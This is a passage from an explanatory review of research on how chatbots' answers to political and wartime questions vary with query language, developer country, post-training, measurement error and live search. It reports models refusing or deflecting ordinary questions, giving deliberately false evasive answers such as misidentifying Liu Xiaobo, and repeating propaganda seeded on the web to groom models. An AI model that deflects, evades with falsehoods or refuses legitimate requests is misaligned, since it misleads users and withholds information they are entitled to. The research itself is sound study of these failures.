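| GLM 4 9B | China | +0.81 | +0.25 |

Before post-training, all seven models already favoured China more when queried in Chinese. If the direction were random, all seven would agree only one time in 64. The average shift was small, at 0.32. It rose to 0.52 after post-training, but Bladon and Bent could not distinguish this increase from chance. Post-training made the effect of language much larger in some models and reversed it in two others. The paper's title therefore describes differences between models better than differences between query languages.

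The small shift before post-training could come from the translation rather than the training corpus, though. Another language model, Claude, translated the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, and that style could have moved all seven models in the same direction.

Mistral shows the largest effect of language, with its score for France rising from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French. The rise might suggest that French questions bring out a French company's preferences, but it is hard to interpret. In English, Mistral gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 9%, compared with 60% in French, so the English score describes a small part of what the model might have written. Bladon and Bent also accept that post-training may reveal an existing preference instead of creating one. Their scenarios test whom a model sides with, not what it recalls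 about an event, and they leave out Taiwan and Tiananmen.

In the Llama experiment by Waight, Yang and colleagues, by contrast, training on scripted news changed the model's answers about China, even though every version then went through the same post-training. Post-training therefore doesn't erase what a model has learned from its corpus, at least when the post-training is as short as in that experiment.

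### Four versions of Gemma on the war in Ukraine

In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested how fine-tuning affects answers about a real war. They compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with three models built from it. Lapa is fine-tuned for Ukrainian and Saiga for Russian. MamayLM, from the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, is also meant for Ukrainian users.

The researchers chose ten disputed narratives, such as the claims that Ukrainians and Russians are "one people", that the United States organised the Euromaidan protests as a coup, and that Ukraine has a "Nazi regime". For each narrative, they asked four models to divide 100% between the factual position and the Russian state's version. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, with two styles of prompt. The expert prompt told the model to act as a neutral historian, rank the arguments on both sides, and not balance them if the evidence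 was unequal. The conversational prompt asked for about three sentences on each position. This gave 240 results in total.

The table gives the results for the expert prompts in Russian. The last column is Kamińska and Klynina's main measure, the sum of a model's deviations from the four-model average across the ten narratives.

| Model | Mean support for the factual position | Distance from the average (69%) | Sum over ten narratives |
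|---|---|---|---|
| Lapa (Ukrainian-oriented) | 50.5% | −18.5 | −185 |
| MamayLM (Ukrainian-oriented) | 77.5% | +8.5 | +85 |
| Saiga (Russian-oriented) | 78% | +9 | +90 |
| Gemma (original) | 70% | +1 | +10 |

The average of the four means is 69%, so each sum is ten times the difference between the model's mean and 69. The sums must add up to zero, so one very low model makes the others look better. Without Lapa, the average would be 75.2%, and Gemma's sum would fall from +10 to −52 with the same answers. Comparing each model with Gemma, the original model, avoids this problem. Lapa supported the factual position 19.5 points less than Gemma, while Saiga supported it 8 points more and MamayLM 7.5 points more.

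Saiga, which was fine-tuned on Russian, rejected the Russian claims most firmly, and the Ukrainian model Lapa rejected them least firmly. This is the reverse of what we would expect if fine-tuning on a language gave a model the political views of its speakers. MamayLM's results show that preparing a model for Ukrainian users doesn't always have the effect it had on Lapa.

The effect of the query language is less clear from the sums. Lapa's sum fell from −95 in English to −120 in Ukrainian and −185 in Russian, while Saiga's rose from +55 to +70 and +90. Because each language has its own average, these figures can't show whether Lapa's support for the factual position was lower in Russian than in English. But the distance between the two models, which have the same origin, doesn't depend on the average. It grew from 15 points in English to 19 in Ukrainian and 27.5 in Russian, the language of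 the attacking state.

Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa learned mainly from Ukrainian literature and everyday writing, while Saiga's texts probably included Russian-language journalism that disputes the Kremlin's claims. They infer this from the results and did not inspect the fine-tuning texts. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning changed the answers, but it can't show which texts caused the change.

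Fine-tuning may have made Lapa worse at the task. A mean of 50.5% is about what a model would score if its percentages were unrelated to the evidence. Kamińska and Klynina reject the idea that Lapa merely tends toward moderate scores, because some of its scores were as low as 30%, but arbitrary scores would also vary widely around 50%. Two findings count against this explanation. Lapa gave the factual position on the Bucha massacre at least 60% in every language and prompt style. On the "Nazi regime" claim, Lapa gave the factual position 30% and Saiga gave it 95%, although both models listed similar facts. Saiga called the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa treated them as legitimate counterarguments. This looks more like the false balance that Samokhodskyi found in Western chatbots than confusion.

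The prompt style sometimes mattered as much as the fine-tuning. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma gave the factual position, that they are, 35% with the expert prompt and 75% with the conversational one. In the expert answer it listed seven arguments for that position and six against, concluded that the evidence for it was much stronger, and then gave it the lower percentage. It may have swapped the two percentages. If the factual position had received 65%, Gemma's mean in the table would be 73% instead of 70%. MamayLM changed even more overall. Its sum in Russian fell from +85 with the expert prompts to −3.75 with the conversational ones.

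On Russia's annexation of Crimea, all four models gave the factual position exactly 75% with the Russian expert prompt, and two of them wrote identical answers. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this agreement to the large number of documents on Crimea's legal status. The identical answers suggest that fine-tuning did not change some of Gemma's answers, so what a model learned earlier can still decide the answer when the later texts add nothing.

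### Attitudes without knowledge of the event

Later training can also affect how a model reacts to an event it knows nothing about. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) made models imitate Russian or Ukrainian military bloggers, either by fine-tuning them on posts written before a certain event or by instructing them to play such a blogger. The researchers then weakened the parts of each model that carried knowledge of the event, checked that the model could no longer recall the event, and showed it snippets of discussion without the identifying details.

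The models' responses were still much like those of the real bloggers. After the Bucha killings, Russian bloggers had mostly responded with conspiracy theories and doubt, while Ukrainian bloggers had mostly appealed to evidence and expressed moral condemnation. A learned attitude can therefore lead a model to dispute a report even if the model has learned nothing false about the event. This could account for some denials in the airstrike study, although limited coverage is a simpler explanation.

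The instruction to play a blogger worked without any fine-tuning, so the models must already have learned both attitudes from their training corpora, and the instruction only selected one. Asking a question in Russian might have a similar but weaker effect, but Gerard and colleagues didn't vary the query language.

### Refusals in Russian and Ukrainian

A chatbot that consistently refuses a question in one language is more likely to be following a rule than repeating the text it was trained on. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, found an early example when they asked Google's Bard, ChatGPT and Bing Chat about Russian, Ukrainian and American politicians and about the war, in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Bard consistently refused to answer Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, even when Google Search provided the information.

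Bard's refusals generally matched censorship guidelines that, according to leaked data from Yandex, the Russian authorities had issued. This doesn't show that Google followed those guidelines, because a cautious rule about political leaders, applied more strictly in Russian, could have had much the same result. Urman and Makhortykh later tested Bard's successor, Gemini, and found that it restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed.

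False claims, however, were more common in both Russian and Ukrainian than in English, including in answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which made fewer errors overall. Less training text or less careful post-training in both languages is a better explanation than a rule that protects Putin in Russian, which can't explain the extra errors in Ukrainian.

### Censorship in Chinese models

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They prohibit content that undermines national unity or social stability and require a security assessment before companies release chatbots that could influence public opinion. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in 100 separate conversations per model.

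When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Refusals were more common in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. The Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution can't explain their behaviour. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, came out before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain its low rate, and that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

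Refusals can't explain why American models describe China more favourably in Chinese. GPT-3.5 refused none of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, yet its Chinese answers were clearly more favourable than its English ones in the audit by Waight and colleagues. If post-training contributes to that difference, it must do so by changing how the models word their answers.

Some models gave false answers instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. This answer is evasive in the same way as GPT-3.5's stories about the wrong event. In Chinese, about 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Post-training that discourages the correct answer could cause such errors, but so could training data from which censors have removed it.

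To separate these causes, researchers can keep a request the same and change only where it is set. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this with requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. They were especially likely to refuse requests that could help people organise, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which suppressed calls for collective action more than criticism. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference, because a model that can help organise a rally in one country has the skill to do so in another.

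*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) used a similar method for historical events, pairing 32 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects with Western parallels, such as Tiananmen with Kent State, where American soldiers shot student protesters in 1970. For 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the Chinese subject but not the Western one. One strict model could account for many of the 29, so the figure doesn't show how common such censorship is.

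The language of the question can also change how a model avoids answering. The Chinese models tested by Liu, Yu and colleagues tended to refuse openly in English, but in Chinese they more often deflected, replying without doing what the user asked. Counting only open refusals would therefore make the Chinese-language answers look less restricted than they are.

Some restrictions operate outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, almost all in Chinese, and the only reply was sometimes the error message "Content Exists Risk". A separate filter probably produced this message, just as one seems to have replaced Alice's correct answer about Bucha. Without the same test in English, we can't tell whether the filter depends on the query language.

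A high refusal rate in one language can have causes other than political control. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures. Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese, but the French model Mistral and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. Chinese law is unlikely to explain the Arabic refusals. Some of the recorded refusals were statements that the model did not know the person, as one would expect from sparse training data or poor transfer of facts between languages.

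### The developer's country and the query language

Besides refusing different questions, models can differ in how favourably they describe people. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) examines how favourably 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). The researchers first asked each model to describe a person, without telling it why. In a new conversation, they showed the model that description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positive the writer's opinion of the person seemed.

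Both the query language and the developer's region affected the answers. In Russian, the models were relatively favourable to figures with pro-Russian or pro-Soviet views. In Chinese, they were relatively favourable to supporters of China and very negative about its critics. The answers divided in broadly similar ways by developer's region. The two influences add up, so the contrast was greater between Chinese models asked in Chinese and American models asked in English. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists.

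Models from the same country also differed when queried in the same language. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures than xAI's Grok, and in Chinese, answers from Alibaba's and Baidu's models differed in their attitude to the West. Neither the query language nor the developer's country can explain these differences, so the companies' choices must matter. Those choices include selecting the training data as well as post-training, and Buyl and colleagues did not try to separate their effects.

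Their method may also exaggerate or hide some effects of language, because each model rated its own descriptions. A model might rate the same text "neutral" in one language and "positive" in another. The researchers subtracted each language's average rating, which corrects for ratings that are higher overall in one language but not for a difference that affects only some figures.

Together with Pan and Xu's results, these findings suggest that the developer's country affects refusals more than the query language does, while both substantially affect how favourably a model describes people. The case for later training is therefore strongest for refusals, weaker for framing, and almost untested for death tolls. Researchers could test it for death tolls by asking an open-weight model the airstrike questions before and after post-training.

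### Training models to agree across languages

If later training can create differences between languages, it might also remove them. The most promising results so far concern simple facts. For example, Ai, Ihsani and Kan got gains from mixed-language training, and Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues got gains by adjusting a model's internal state.

Political preferences have proved harder to change, at least with instructions. Salnikov and colleagues found that simple instructions to avoid bias had only a limited effect on which national viewpoint a model chose. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its score for China fell from +3.09 to +1.37 when asked who had acted more justifiably, and moved from −3.11 to −1.99 on the opposite question. Averaged over both questions, a little over half of the preference remained. Training towards the same answer in every language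 might work better than an instruction, but someone would have to choose that answer. Developers could use the best available record of deaths for a question about an airstrike, but they have no such record for deciding whether a government is legitimate.

Waight and colleagues warn that making answers consistent may remove the visible difference between languages but leave the influence of state media in place. In the invented shelling of Orsava, suppose a model has learned from government-scripted news to give 9 deaths in the army's language, but gives the correct figure of 20 in the town's. Training for agreement alone would succeed equally well whether the model learned to give 20, 9 or 14 in both languages. If it learned to give 9, the government's figure would spread to the town's language, and users could no longer discover the problem by asking in both. Developers would need to check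 the shared answer against independent evidence as well as check that the languages agree.

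## How much of the difference is produced by the measurement

Unequal coverage, state control, failed recall and later training all explain differences in the model itself. Part of a reported gap could also come from the experiment. The model may answer differently each time, even when the question is the same, a translator may have changed the question, or the answers may be rated less reliably in one language. These errors can also hide a real gap.

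### Two batches of answers in one language

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the army shelled the market in Orsava, and it answers yes 90% of the time in the town's language and 60% of the time in the army's (both numbers are invented). If the researcher collects one answer in each language, the two will conflict 42% of the time. Most of this conflict would occur even without changing the language, because two answers in the army's language will conflict 48% of the time, and two in the town's language 18%. The average, 33%, is the *same-language baseline*. Only the 9 points above it come from changing the language.

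If $p$ and $q$ are the shares of yes answers in the two languages, the excess is

$$\underbrace{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}_{\text{between languages}}-\underbrace{\left[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\right]}_{\text{same-language baseline}}=(p-q)^2$$

A 9-point excess in conflicting answers corresponds to a 30-point difference between languages in how often the model says yes. The raw count of conflicting answers therefore overstates the effect of language, while the excess understates it. Comparing the rates of yes answers in the two languages is clearer, but it requires repeated answers in each.

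Noise matters less for the death tolls of airstrikes than for the Jensen–Shannon distance. It can push the gap in death tolls in either direction, so it largely cancels out over many strikes. The Jensen–Shannon distance can't be negative, so noise tends to increase it. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* collected 20 answers per question in each language. If a model split evenly between two possible answers in both languages, chance alone would put the two sets of 20 about 0.1 apart on average. The smallest average distance in the paper, 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish, is only slightly larger. Many of the questions probably had one clear favourite answer and therefore less noise, but questions with many plausible answers would have more.

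### Identical questions about the war in Ukraine

*Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) measured how much chatbots' answers vary on questions about Russian disinformation. In October 2023, four people each asked Perplexity, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat the same 28 questions, in new chats and from the same university network. All the questions were in English, so the audit provides a baseline for variation within one language but no evidence on the effect of changing the language.

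The researchers rated each answer as accurate, partly accurate, false or missing. Two runs of the same chatbot got different ratings on between 1 and 15 of the 28 questions (3% to 53%). In one run, Bard denied that Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, and in another it called genocide there a realistic possibility. Even when the language stayed the same, the three chatbots' figures for Russian soldiers killed by August 2023 ranged from 34,000 to 300,000.

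The variation also depended on the question. All three chatbots consistently rejected the claims that Ukraine made up the Bucha massacre and that Nazis rule Ukraine. A baseline measured on one question is therefore a poor guide to the variation on another. These chatbots also searched the web, so some of the variation may come from the pages they found.

The same five researchers asked the 28 questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian for another audit, *LLMs as information warriors?* (Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues, 2024). They collected one answer to each question in each language in October 2023 and again in May 2024. They did not examine how much answers to the same prompt varied, but the English runs suggest how large that variation could be. The table converts their May 2024 percentages into numbers of accurate answers out of 28.

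| Chatbot | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 21 | 17 | 7 |
| Copilot (formerly Bing Chat) | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Perplexity | 27 | 25 | 23 |

The number of accurate answers differs between Ukrainian and Russian by one for Copilot and two for Perplexity, which could easily be chance. For Gemini it differs by ten. Even if half of Gemini's answers switched at random between accurate and not accurate from one run to the next, a net difference of ten or more would occur only about 1% of the time. In 2023, Gemini's predecessor, Bard, also did worse in Russian, with 56% of its answers accurate, compared with 96% in Ukrainian.

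A chatbot can score low because it fails to answer, rather than because it gives false information. In 2023, Perplexity answered only 4% of the Russian questions accurately, because it could not reliably write Russian and gave no relevant answer to 86% of them. Seven months later, its accuracy in Russian was 82%.

### When one language has more scatter

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports significantly more variation between runs in languages with less training text. Answers in such a language will seem to conflict more with those in other languages, even if the typical answer is the same. Lower accuracy has a similar effect, because two correct answers always agree but two wrong ones often don't. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* therefore tests consistency separately for answer pairs where both, one or neither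 is correct.

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the gap between languages on factual questions comes from random variation in a model's answers to the same question. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. They asked each question ten times in the article's language and in other languages, and measured how far apart the answers were. The distance between languages shrank as they averaged more answers. When they averaged all ten, the remaining distance for about 90% of questions was no larger than the usual distance between differently worded correct answers. A multiple-choice test gave a similar result for 95% of questions.

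This partly contradicts the view that models can't access facts they learned in another language. If a model couldn't access a fact in Hebrew, its Hebrew guesses wouldn't centre on the right answer. But the questions had undisputed answers, so the result doesn't show that differences on contested subjects are mostly random variation.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem, because a model can reliably repeat an answer that isn't typical of those it gives at ordinary settings. When Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a founding year that was actually 1992, it always answered 1986 at temperature zero, but its answers averaged 1991.7 at the default temperature. Zhou and Zhang's comparison of Chinese and English used one answer per question at temperature zero, so some of the conflicts it found between the two languages may come from errors of this kind.

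Scatter could also produce a gap in average death tolls, because a model can overstate a toll by any amount but can't go below zero. Suppose a model gives tolls of 10, 12 and 14 in one language and 4, 12 and 44 in another. The median is 12 in both, but the averages are 12 and 20, a gap of 50% by the airstrike study's formula. Steinert and Kazenwadel averaged the tolls, so more scatter in Arabic and Kurmanji would have widened the gaps they found. More scatter is plausible for Kurmanji, which has little training text, but less so for Arabic. Comparing medians would show how much scatter matters.

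### Changing the language and changing the prompt

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of query language with that of other changes to a prompt. The researchers asked nine models about 24 political issues, such as which side is justified in the war between Russia and Ukraine. They worded each question in three ways and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Then they added an argument for the other side, added arguments for both sides, turned the question around, or asked it in the languages of the countries involved.

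Two of the models could not answer the translated prompts. The table adds up the results for the other seven.

| Change to the prompt | Changed stances | Cases tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language | 30 | 126 | 24% |
| Argument for the other side | 27 | 168 | 16% |
| Arguments for both sides | 25 | 168 | 15% |
| Question turned around | 15 | 168 | 9% |

Alali and colleagues conclude that language has the strongest effect on a model's stance. However, in seven disputes they used two languages and counted a change in either one, so each model had two chances to change its stance. Counting each language separately gives 175 comparisons. If no model changed its stance in both languages of the same dispute, the share of comparisons with a change falls to 17%, about the same as for an opposing argument.

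The English answers also give a rough baseline for how often a model's stance changes when the language doesn't. For the same seven models, at least one of the three English wordings produced the opposite stance in 24 of 168 cases. Six of those cases concern Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. If a model is evenly split on a dispute, its majority answers in two languages will differ half the time by chance.

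In the disputes with two languages, the stance reversed between them in 36.7% of cases, which matches 18 of 49. In the dispute over the Aegean islands, for example, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. This reversal is better evidence of a language effect than a reversal on Kashmir, because the model's three English answers on the Aegean all agreed.

The models rarely changed their stances on the wars. None of the seven changed its stance on who was justified in the war in Ukraine, in either language or after any other change to the prompt. Only DeepSeek changed its stance on who owns Crimea, and only o3-mini changed its stance on which side is justified in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, each under one type of change. This is compatible with Chupilkin's results, which show a difference in degree.

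### Errors in translation

Repeated runs can't correct a bad translation, because every run uses the same wording. Suppose the question about Orsava asks for "casualties", and the word in the town's language includes the wounded while the word in the army's language covers only the dead. The model would then give a higher toll in the town's language, however many times the question was run.

Alali and colleagues consider translation errors unlikely, but one of their examples contains one. Their question about the war is which side is justified in the Ukrainian version, but roughly which side "came forward" in the conflict in the Russian version, which doesn't mention justification. The models may have inferred the intended meaning from the answer options, but their unchanged stance in Russian is still weaker evidence than it seems.

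Steinert and Kazenwadel had GPT-3.5 translate the questions they asked it, but that doesn't guarantee that the model treats the two versions alike. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025), Microsoft's Copilot gave inconsistent answers to questions it had translated itself. The native speakers who checked a sample of the translations for the airstrike study would probably have noticed a wrong word, but could have missed a slightly milder one.

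Chupilkin's audit used one translation throughout, so its margins of error don't account for the effects of wording. If a poor translation shifts agreement with one statement by 25 points, the balance moves by 2.5 points. The difference between Russian and Mandarin is only 2.25 points, so a single bad translation could explain why answers in Mandarin appear to lean further towards Russia than answers in Russian. Errors of that size would have to affect about ten of the twenty statements, and all favour the same side, to produce the gap of 25.5 points between Russian and Ukrainian.

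A better check is to use several independent translations. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Most of the larger differences between languages remained with new translations. But when they reworded the questions in all three languages, some differences changed size or even direction. They conclude that a score describes a model only under the language, wording and questionnaire used to measure it.

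### Answer formats and judges

Forced choices can hide a difference by allowing only a few answers, which may be why Salnikov and colleagues found so little effect of language. They can also create a difference, since a tiny change can switch the answer of a model that is evenly split between two options. *Friend or Foe?* summarises earlier research showing that models give substantively different answers when they don't have to choose from fixed options. In Kamińska and Klynina's own experiment, changing the prompt style could reverse which position Gemma favoured.

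A reversed question may also not be the opposite of the original. Alali and colleagues turned "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" into "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?" A model can answer yes to both without contradicting itself. Eight of the nine models shifted their stance on this issue under exactly one type of change, and the reworded question may explain some of those shifts. It can't explain DeepSeek's, because reversing the question didn't change that model's stance on any issue.

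Numerical scales cause a different problem, because scores in some languages, possibly including Sango, may shift towards the middle of the scale. Subtracting each language's average score doesn't correct for this.

Random errors by the person or model rating the answers shrink the measured gap between languages. If the Chinese answer is really the more favourable one in 80% of pairs, a judge who picks the wrong answer at random 10% of the time will report 74%. A judge that consistently misreads one language, or mistakes the flat style of a translation for neutrality, can create a gap where none exists. Piratla and colleagues found that their model judge made slightly more errors outside English. For some questions, they avoided the problem by asking for a year and having a simple program check it.

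Alali and colleagues translated the answers into English and had a small model classify them. A human check of 60 classifications found 58 correct, but a random sample of that size would include only about ten answers to translated prompts, too few to show whether the model was less reliable on those. Guey and colleagues used a second model as a check, but two models can make the same mistake. That risk is small when the models only have to spot an inventor's name, but larger when they have to rate tone.

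### Which findings survive

Noise and translation probably explain many reported conflicts between single answers, but not the largest gaps in one direction. The finding that models are more favourable to China in Chinese is the best protected against measurement error. Waight, Yang and colleagues hid the original language from human raters, corrected for errors made by the models they used as judges, and found almost no average difference on questions about other countries. Popov's 37-point advantage in Russian is also too large to be noise in a study with nearly 76,000 answers, and translation is unlikely to remove his name.

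The gap Chupilkin found between Russian and Ukrainian also holds up, although he did not register his analysis in advance and someone who speaks both languages should check the statements. The smaller differences he found, including the one between Russian and Mandarin, are less certain.

In the airstrike study, the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size. The study did 50 runs per strike in each language, and the tolls were lower in the attacker's language in two unrelated language pairs. A translation error could explain this only if it favoured the same side in both pairs. The size of the gap, about a third, is less certain because it depends on averages that a few very high tolls can distort. The study also found 52 evasive answers in Turkish and none in Kurmanji, a difference far too large to be random variation between runs, though different wording might change the number.

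Smirnov's two conversations, the three descriptions of Tiananmen and DeepSeek's Russian answers in Samokhodskyi's audit have no same-language baseline. These results may well be right, but nobody can tell how typical they are without asking the same questions again in the same language. Repeating Samokhodskyi's seven questions 20 times in each of his three languages would take only 420 answers per chatbot.

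## Whether the difference comes from training text or from live search

Asking a question repeatedly shows how stable the answer is, but not where it comes from. Many chatbots now use *live search*, retrieving current web pages and using them in the answer. If such a chatbot gives different death tolls in Hebrew and Arabic, it may have learned different things in the two languages during training, or its searches may have found different pages.

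Answers can differ by language even without live search. GPT-3.5 in the airstrike study and the Llama models that Waight, Yang and colleagues trained on scripted news all answered from their parameters alone. But these tests may not reflect what users see now, because a web page can correct a wrong toll that the model learned in training, or replace a correct one.

The University of Oxford reports that 10% of people in its Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7%. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Only 4% of those who use chatbots for news regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, so most rely on the chatbot's summary.

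### Where language enters a search

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the invented shelling of Orsava in the army's language. The language can influence the answer at four steps:

1. **The search query.** The model turns the question into search terms, probably in the army's language and with that language's spelling of the town.
2. **The ranking.** A search engine returns a list of pages, and those that contain the search terms are likely to rank highest.
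3. **The choice of sources.** The model reads some of the pages and decides which to use and cite.
4. **The summary.** The model writes the answer in the army's language and translates whatever it found in other languages.

Language might also affect whether the chatbot searches at all. In an audit discussed below, each of the four chatbots decided whether to search the web (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Additional methodological details appendix for "LLMs grooming or data voids?"*). A chatbot that searched when asked in English but not in Persian would produce the pattern the ADL found in March 2026, when some Persian answers did not mention the current war.

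There is little evidence on the first two steps. Censorship can affect the ranking by limiting which pages exist. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, notes that most Russian-language web content comes from Russia, where publicly opposing the war can bring up to 15 years in prison. Even a fair search engine would therefore find few critical pages from inside the country. *SWARM* (2026) could be used to measure this, because it contains search results in several languages, labelled by people for Russian propaganda. Ram's comparison of answers about Gaza by language and region found differences in sources, but these could arise at any of the first three steps.

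### When two pages disagree

The third step has the best evidence. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same two Wikipedia articles, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and changed only the language of the question. Each question was about a fact that editors had added to the non-English article but that was missing from the English one. In one version of the test, the English article lacked the fact, and in the other, the researchers inserted a conflicting version, such as a different number, date or name. For each model, they kept only facts from after its training and questions it got wrong without the articles, so it had to rely on what it read.

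When the English article lacked the fact, the five commercial models used the foreign-language article about equally well whether the question was in English or in that article's language. Three small open-weight models used it 12 to 18 percentage points less often when asked in English. When the articles conflicted, all eight models tended to follow the one in the language of the question. On average, they gave the foreign-language article's version 55.7 percentage points more often when asked in that article's language than when asked in English.

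Ki and colleagues then swapped the two versions of each fact, and the preference reversed. GPT-5.5 gave the English article's version in 76.5% of its answers in English but 20.4% of its answers in the other languages. They also report that the preference remained when they added a search step that retrieved the documents.

These rates show how large a gap live search could create on its own. Suppose a search about Orsava returns one page in the town's language with 20 dead and one in the army's language with 9. If the model picks between them as GPT-5.5 did, and always gives one of the two figures, the average tolls are

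$$0.765 \times 20 + 0.235 \times 9 \approx 17.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.204 \times 20 + 0.796 \times 9 \approx 11.2$$

The airstrike study's formula gives a gap of 43% here, wider than the gap of about a third in GPT-3.5's answers, even though this model learned nothing about Orsava in training. This calculation is only an illustration, because English was always one of the two languages in the experiment and the questions came from Wikipedia articles on all kinds of subjects. A model that learned about a famous attack in training may also rely on a foreign-language page that matches what it learned. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) studied conflicts between facts learned in training and retrieved facts, and concluded that the outcome depends on the languages involved.

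Older experiments found a weaker preference. In *Faux Polyglot* (2024), six models drew their answers from documents in the query language 42% of the time and from documents in other languages 30%. Only 9% of answers combined both, so users rarely learned that the sources differed. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models sometimes cite a less relevant document because of its language.

Fine-tuning can remove most of the preference. It reduced Llama 3.1's gap from 63 points to 1.5. But Ki and colleagues knew which version was original and trained the models to favour it, whereas a developer often wouldn't know which page to favour on a disputed airstrike.

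### Audits of Russian sources in chatbot answers

Most audits of live search concern Russian state media and sites linked to the Russian government. The best known of these is the Pravda network, whose sites republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots the following month with 13 English prompts, entered four times each from Britain and Switzerland. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) put 15 questions about the war to four chatbots in five languages. That study was done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches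 extremism and disinformation.

Two audits from 2026 used more obscure claims. The British think tank Demos tested five models with stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under EU sanctions (Nilsson-Julien, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 2026). The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims with little or no mainstream coverage (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026).

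| Audit | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Repeated a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Cited a source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |
| Demos | Endorsed the group's claims or treated them as legitimate | 16.6% |
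| GDI | Repeated a false or contested claim | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

The rates differ so much partly because the audits counted different things. A chatbot can cite a Pravda site to debunk it, and GDI counted a claim as repeated even if the answer flagged it as unverified. Among answers that repeated a claim, Mistral stated it as fact in 48% and Claude in 28%. That is about 34% and 20% of all their answers to these questions, still well above the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found.

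The choice of questions explains much of the rest. GDI, for example, asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media had reported this, but it had not happened. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes. In the audit by Maristany de las Casas, Russian state sources came up 11% of the time for neutral questions and 24% of the time for requests for material to support a pro-Russian position.

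The Demos figures may also be weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the audit used a model that was available only to developers and has since been retired.

### Deliberate seeding or a lack of other pages

NewsGuard attributed its results to *LLM grooming*, the practice of flooding the web with false claims so that language models learn them in training or find them in searches. Alyukov and colleagues propose a different explanation, *data voids*, which are topics on which reliable sources have published so little that poor ones dominate the search results. Data voids cause a problem in search similar to the one long-tail knowledge causes in training, because in both cases the model has few good documents to draw on.

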